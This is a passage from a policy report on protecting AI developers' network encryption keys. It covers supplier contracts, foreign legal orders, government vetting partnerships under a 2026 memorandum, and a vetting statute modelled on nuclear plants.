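The best argument that commercial equipment can suffice is that the NSA accepts two layers of it for protecting classified information. The agency publishes a design for linking several sites this way, and NSA's *Capability Packages* dates the latest version to 27 March 2026. A developer can follow the design without joining the NSA's programme. But government users also choose from products the NSA has listed, register their systems with it, and employ administrators the government has investigated. A private copy has the same two layers but fewer of these safeguards.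 It probably protects well against a flaw in one product, but much less well against a state that has spent years infiltrating both suppliers.

### Legal orders and staff in other countries

A supplier may also give up keys because a court or government requires it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can make a supplier under US jurisdiction hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even from a server abroad. A court can forbid the supplier to tell its customer for a time. If the supplier controls the key, the developer may never learn that anyone used it. An order to the supplier produces mainly encrypted data if the developer holds the key in its own HSM, and the authorities then have to go to the developer to get that data decrypted.

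Some vendors advertise protection from such orders. Fortanix, a key-management company, writes that American courts cannot request keys under the CLOUD Act because of how its Dutch subsidiary is owned. This is a sales claim, and a developer should get its own legal advice before relying on it. The Act applies to data a company controls, so a court could ask whether an American parent or affiliate can in practice reach the keys.

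For an American developer worried about espionage, orders from other governments are the greater danger. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new British users, after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide access. Apple could withdraw the feature publicly, but an engineer at an encryptor maker's overseas office may have no such option if local security officials pressure him, and local law applies to him wherever the company has its headquarters.

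Even the Pentagon has had trouble overseeing a cloud supplier. The news organisation ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. It found that the "digital escorts" in the United States who supervised them often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. The escorts had clearances but, like the Army's untrained alternates, could easily miss a wrong step. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

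A developer should ask each supplier where the people who write, sign and support its firmware live, and whether a subcontractor employs them. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a NIST control on supplier reviews that covers foreign ownership, control or influence. The answers can change when a supplier is sold, so the developer has to repeat the review after any sale.

### Custody terms in a supplier contract

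The developer can extend custody rules to people it doesn't employ only by contract. Thiergart and colleagues require suppliers to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors, with checks that reach fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, and assign Sensitivity Levels to outside developers' staff. An encryptor maker is unlikely to put hundreds of engineers through a "Private SF-86" for an order of six devices, so the developer will get further by asking for strict vetting of the few people who can sign firmware.

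| Contract term | What the developer gains | What the term cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Names and vetting of staff who can sign firmware or reach keys | A short list of people to ask about after an incident | Show that the vetting was honest |
| Two people to sign each firmware release | Protection from one corrupt engineer | Stop a decision by the company itself |
| Original logs, and a right to inspect without notice | Evidence the supplier has not summarised | Reveal actions that left no log entry |
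| Notice of incidents within 24 hours, and of legal orders where the law allows | Time to change keys | Override a court's order of secrecy |
| Notice of a change of owner, with a right to cancel | A chance to leave before the new owner takes over | Supply a replacement |
| Failed devices stay with the developer | No old keys leave the building inside broken equipment | Find a flaw in devices still in use |

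NSA and CISA recommend that cloud service agreements describe the provider's key-management policies, including how the provider isolates itself from keys the customer controls. The developer should also add a deadline for the provider to destroy every copy of a deleted key.

Whether a supplier agrees depends on the developer's bargaining power. The largest AI developers spend billions on computing and can probably negotiate special terms with a cloud company. Their orders from an encryptor maker are tiny by comparison, but a developer could offer to pay for the extra work or join other developers in asking for the same terms.

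Damages are a poor remedy here too. If a maker sells the developer six encryptors for $50,000 each and limits its liability to the purchase price, it owes at most $300,000, even if corrupt firmware exposes a year of research. A contract also gives the developer no power to prosecute anyone, and a supplier acting under a foreign government's orders has already decided that breaking the contract is the lesser risk.

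The developer should back each supplier promise with a check that doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. On a closed network, firmware updates arrive only when staff carry them in, so the developer can choose when. A maker under orders might prepare a special version for one target, so two people can compare the update's fingerprint with one obtained separately from another customer. They can then install the update on a spare device and watch it for a week before installing it on a live link. These checks would catch a clumsy change or one aimed at a single customer, but probably not a subtle weakness in the version everyone receives.

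## Getting help from the government

A contract gives a developer little protection against a supplier who acts on a foreign state's orders, and the developer's own investigators can't see what intelligence agencies know about its staff. Only a government can provide some parts of the COMSEC system: a search of government files on each custodian, a second record of the keys in an office that doesn't depend on the company's fees, and criminal penalties written for people who hold keys. A developer could try to get them by winning classified work, accepting the government's offer of help with vetting, or persuading Congress to pass a law like the one for nuclear power plants.

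| | Classified contract | Voluntary help with vetting | Law on the nuclear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of government files | Yes, for staff who need clearances for the contract | Perhaps, if an agency agrees | FBI criminal records, but intelligence files only if Congress adds them |
| Outside record of keys | Yes, for the government's keys | No | Only if Congress adds one |
| Criminal penalties for custodians | Yes, for the government's keys | No | Only if Congress adds them |
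| Available in December 2026 | Yes | Announced, with no known results | No |

### Becoming a cleared contractor

A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified information, and it can't apply for one itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for particular work.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most of these cases, then examines who owns and influences the company. The company must declare any foreign investor holding 5% or more of a class of its shares, as well as foreign directors, debts and income. This could take some time for AI developers, because several have raised large sums abroad. OpenAI's investors, for example, include MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government. A listed company such as Anthropic also has to watch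 for changes in ownership as its shares trade.

A company with foreign investors can still qualify if it accepts restrictions. These range from a board resolution that keeps a small investor away from classified matters to an arrangement in which cleared US citizens vote a foreign owner's shares. The rules are stricter for COMSEC than for most classified information, and a company under foreign control may need a separate government finding that its access serves the national interest.

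The company's senior manager, its facility security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme must also get clearances. If the contract calls for a COMSEC account, the company can then open one, and the NSA can start sending keys.

Suppose a developer has a contract to run a model for a defence agency, and the NSA sends four keys for the line between them. The central office has those four keys on record, and the custodian's count matches. The 20 keys on the developer's three-site training network are not in the central office's records, because they came from the developer's own HSMs and no producer reported them. If a custodian sold one of those 20, the next government inventory would still find all four NSA keys and would not detect the sale.

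The developer can't get clearances for its training-network custodians just to have them investigated. Under the industrial security rules, contractors must request as few clearances as the work requires and must not build pools of cleared employees. If two of the 12 people with access to training keys also work on the contract, the government will investigate those two. The developer won't see the findings, but it will learn if the government withdraws a clearance, and can then suspend that person's access to the developer's own keys.

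The experience may be more useful to the developer than those two investigations. Its staff will have run a real account, gone through a government audit and learned which rules people find hardest to follow, all of which they can apply to the private network.

OpenAI is already doing classified work. Its job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes an Industrial Security team that arranges clearances, briefings and government approvals for employees on classified programmes. The specialist keeps records in the government's clearance systems and supports self-inspections and customer reviews. Applicants need active Top Secret eligibility and current access to sensitive compartmented information. The duties all concern classified government work, and the advertisement mentions neither a COMSEC account nor the training network. OpenAI may guard its training keys well, but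 other staff would do that under other rules.

### Putting the training network under the contract

An agency could bring the training network under the government's rules by paying for the training. Under the executive order on classification, the government may classify information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A model that a developer trained for an agency on classified data would qualify. The lines between the sites would then carry classified traffic, and the government would have to approve the encryptors and keys.

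Everyone able to read that traffic would need a clearance, so in practice almost all of them would have to be US citizens. The project would lose its foreign researchers, and the developer could not freely sell the result. These restrictions may be acceptable on a separate network used to build one model for the government, but they would be a great deal to accept for better key custody on the network where the company does most of its research.

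### What the June memorandum offers

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies.

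The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks the company's systems, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* points out that no company has to join. An agency could also run a partnership without any vetting. The memorandum creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and it doesn't change existing law, so California's rules on background reports still apply.

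Khawam and Schnabel suggest in Just Security that the government could keep any sensitive counterintelligence findings and give the company only a recommendation on access. If an agency knew that a foreign intelligence service ran the Dubai trading company a candidate consulted for, it could advise against giving him keys without revealing how it knew. His handlers would learn much less from that advice than from a copy of an investigator's report.

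The same arrangement would hurt an honest candidate, because he can't correct a mistake that nobody will describe to him. The developer would also be in difficulty if he sued for national origin discrimination, because federal law excuses an employer who follows a national security requirement imposed under a statute or executive order, but voluntary advice may not count as one. The agency should therefore at least tell the developer whether its concern is about the candidate or about someone who might pressure him, and a second official should review any refusal.

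Shared threat intelligence could provide some of the same help without requiring the government to judge any individual. If an agency told the developer which front companies were recruiting AI engineers that year, the developer's interviewers could recognise the Dubai firm. The agency may classify the list, in which case the developer would need a few people with security clearances to receive it.

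### What has happened since June

No agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership by early December 2026, two months after the deadline. One may exist unannounced, since neither side would want to publicize whom it was checking.

The most prominent later step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. Staff vetting is not among the four layers, and the accord creates no regulatory requirements. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it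 refers only vaguely to future laws.

The accord could still help with key accounting. Its signatories have accepted that an outside auditor should report to an independent board committee, which is roughly what a developer needs for its second record of keys. A company could ask the same auditor to check the key register, though the accord doesn't require it.

Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October, the NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI-related incidents from its Super Intelligence Security Center. This is apparently the new name of the AI Security Center, through which the NSA was to develop the June partnerships.

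| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the vetting of custodians |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | In force as an order to agencies | Allows help, but no known case yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise by six companies | None |
| Order on terminology | In force | None |
| NSA incident guidance | Published advice | No vetting service |

### How nuclear plants vet their staff

US nuclear power plants are one example of how a compulsory system for private employers can work. Most of the companies are privately owned and most of their workers have no security clearance, but a hiring mistake could endanger the public.

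The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, 10 CFR 73.56, covers anyone who may enter a nuclear plant's protected areas without an escort or who could interfere with its safety or security systems from a computer. Candidates consent in writing and disclose their personal history. The plant then confirms their identity, checks their past jobs and credit record, and asks people who know them about their character. A psychologist or psychiatrist oversees an assessment of whether they are trustworthy and reliable.

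A nuclear plant takes a worker's fingerprints and, under 42 U.S.C. § 2169, which Congress passed in 1986, sends them through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the FBI, which searches its criminal records. The results come back the same way, and a plant official decides whether to trust the worker, subject to minimum standards set by the government.

Once a worker has access, supervisors and colleagues must watch for signs of trouble and report them, and he must report his own arrests. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and every three years for the most sensitive jobs, which include administering plant networks.

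The rules also protect the candidate. He can correct the FBI's information before a final decision, and the plant can't refuse him solely because of an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome. If the plant turns him down, it must give its reasons and let him ask for a review by someone who had no part in the decision. Plants share access records, so a worker whom one plant has dismissed as untrustworthy can't simply start afresh at another. The plants audit their own programmes every two years, and the commission inspects them and can impose fines.

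These checks have missed people. Sharif Mobley, an American labourer, worked at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 after passing the required checks. In 2010 Yemen arrested him in a sweep against suspected members of al-Qaeda. Nothing suggests that he harmed a plant. He had no criminal record that would have kept him out, and a spy recruited to steal keys probably wouldn't have one either.

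### What a rule for AI custodians would need

Congress could not simply extend the nuclear rule to AI developers, because that rule relies on institutions that AI doesn't have.

| Nuclear plants | What an AI rule would need |
|---|---|
| The commission licenses every plant | A definition of the companies covered, and an agency to supervise them |
| The rule covers people with unescorted access | A list of posts, including everyone who can approve, load or restore a registered key |
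| Fingerprints go to the FBI through the commission | A statute that lets the new supervisor send prints and receive results |
| The plant makes the decision | The same arrangement, with reasons in writing |
| Plants share access records | Permission for developers to share refusals, and a way to correct them |
| The commission inspects and fines | Inspectors who can work inside a closed network |

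Even an exact copy of an existing background-check statute would allow a search of criminal records only. To find out whether a candidate secretly works for a foreign employer, Congress would have to add a check of intelligence files and a special appeal for candidates rejected for classified reasons. An independent reviewer with a clearance could read the file and tell the candidate as much as possible. The statute would also have to override California's disclosure rules for reports that describe a counterintelligence concern.

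The nuclear industry also has something close to a central office of record. Plants and other licensees report transfers of special nuclear material, such as enriched uranium, to a national database. The sender and the receiver both file, so neither can hide a shipment by changing its own books. An AI statute could create a similar office for keys. It should hold only each key's fingerprint and location, because an agency with the keys themselves and a tap on the line could read the company's research. Like an outside audit firm, the office would need reports straight from the HSMs or an inspector at each key change.

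Congress could also make it a crime to knowingly disclose a registered key, which would fill the gap that section 798 leaves. The offence should exclude reports to regulators about bad security, so that a careless company can't use it to deter custodians from reporting problems.

The rule would cover few people. If ten developers each had 12 custodians, a supervisor would handle 120 files. Passing any law at all would be the hard part. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that there was still no agreement on AI legislation and that Trump still opposed regulation. A narrow bill on vetting might do better than a broad one on AI safety, since it would help companies do something many already want to do. But employers and privacy groups would probably fight over how many jobs it covered.

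### Delay and the loss of foreign staff

The three-site network needs about six new custodians a year. If a government check takes six months, three candidates will be waiting at any time, and the company will pay them while they do other work. If it takes two months, only one will be waiting. For a government COMSEC account, the company can't shorten the wait with interim clearances, because the rules require final ones.

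The wait for a background check may be getting shorter. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported that DCSA is using AI to make many small decisions in an investigation and then pass them to a human. This should speed up cases where all the records are in American databases, but it will help less when someone grew up in a country that doesn't respond to the agency's inquiries.

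The effect on foreign staff depends on how far the vetting extends. According to figures that Khawam and Schnabel cite from MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. They also cite a report that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give the same administration a list of its foreign staff.

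The developer can reduce this risk by sending the government only the names of its 12 custodians, with their consent, and getting a written promise that the agencies will use the names for nothing else. The promise would be hard to enforce, but a list of 12 custodians would reveal much less than a staff list and would include few of the world's best researchers.

### When the helper is also a customer

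The agencies named in the June memorandum also want other things from AI companies. The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary testing of models, and a senior official said it wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Pentagon buys the models. An agency that vets a company's custodians would learn who guards the company's keys while negotiating with it over testing, price or permitted uses.

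The memorandum gives the government considerable leverage. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable or substantially alter an AI system the military depends on. A developer that lost its classified contracts in such a dispute would eventually lose its facility clearance and its COMSEC account.

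Presidents can also use clearances as a punishment. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former CISA director who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump took similar action against law firms that had represented his opponents or hired people he disliked. Trial judges struck down four of those orders in 2025, and the government appealed. Individuals have much less chance in court, because judges have been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

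A developer should not require a government clearance to hold its own keys, because an agency could then stop every key change on the network by suspending 12 people's clearances. It should treat the government's opinion as one part of its own vetting. If the government gives a specific warning about one custodian, the company should suspend his access that day while it investigates. If an agency withdraws its approval of everyone at once without giving reasons for each person, the audit committee should decide what to do.

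### The case for a public programme

Some AI security researchers doubt that companies can reach the highest level of protection even with this kind of help. RAND judged in a 2024 report that defending model weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community. Nevo also argues that companies will spend too little on security, because they bear only part of the damage from a theft and fear falling behind competitors who spend less.

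Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year effort led from the White House. CISA and DCSA would design staff screening for sensitive AI jobs, with changes to employment law where necessary. Nevo cites the nuclear commission as a precedent. Intelligence agencies would speed up clearances for a few people at each company so that those people could receive warnings. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with the methods of a foreign state. Some tests would start with an employee's credentials, which is the best available way to find out whether a corrupt custodian could get a key out.

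The government would also build secure data centres, starting with small pilots that run finished models and moving on to full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own the sites and operate them with companies, much as it does the national laboratories. Nevo aims to have the tools ready before anyone needs them, so companies would not have to adopt all of them at once.

The underinvestment argument is persuasive for key custody. If a stolen link key lets another country copy a year of research, the developer loses some of its lead, but the public bears any danger from a hostile state having the model. The quarterly attacks also seem worthwhile, because a company can't hire a firm with the CIA's methods, and a paperwork audit wouldn't replace the attacks.

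The screening plan is weaker because it relies on CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Government custody also doesn't guarantee secrecy. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The next year, other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disabled computers around the world. Nevo notes that agencies have sometimes kept their tamper-protection technology from industry because it is sensitive.

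The pilot data centres would do little to protect the keys in the three-site example, since they would run models but not train them. The developer's research traffic would still travel between its own sites under its own keys. Only the full-scale centres could bring that work under government protection, and the government would own those buildings and control who entered them. Foreign spies could not easily bribe the government, but the developer would have to trust it not to read its research or lock it out during a dispute.
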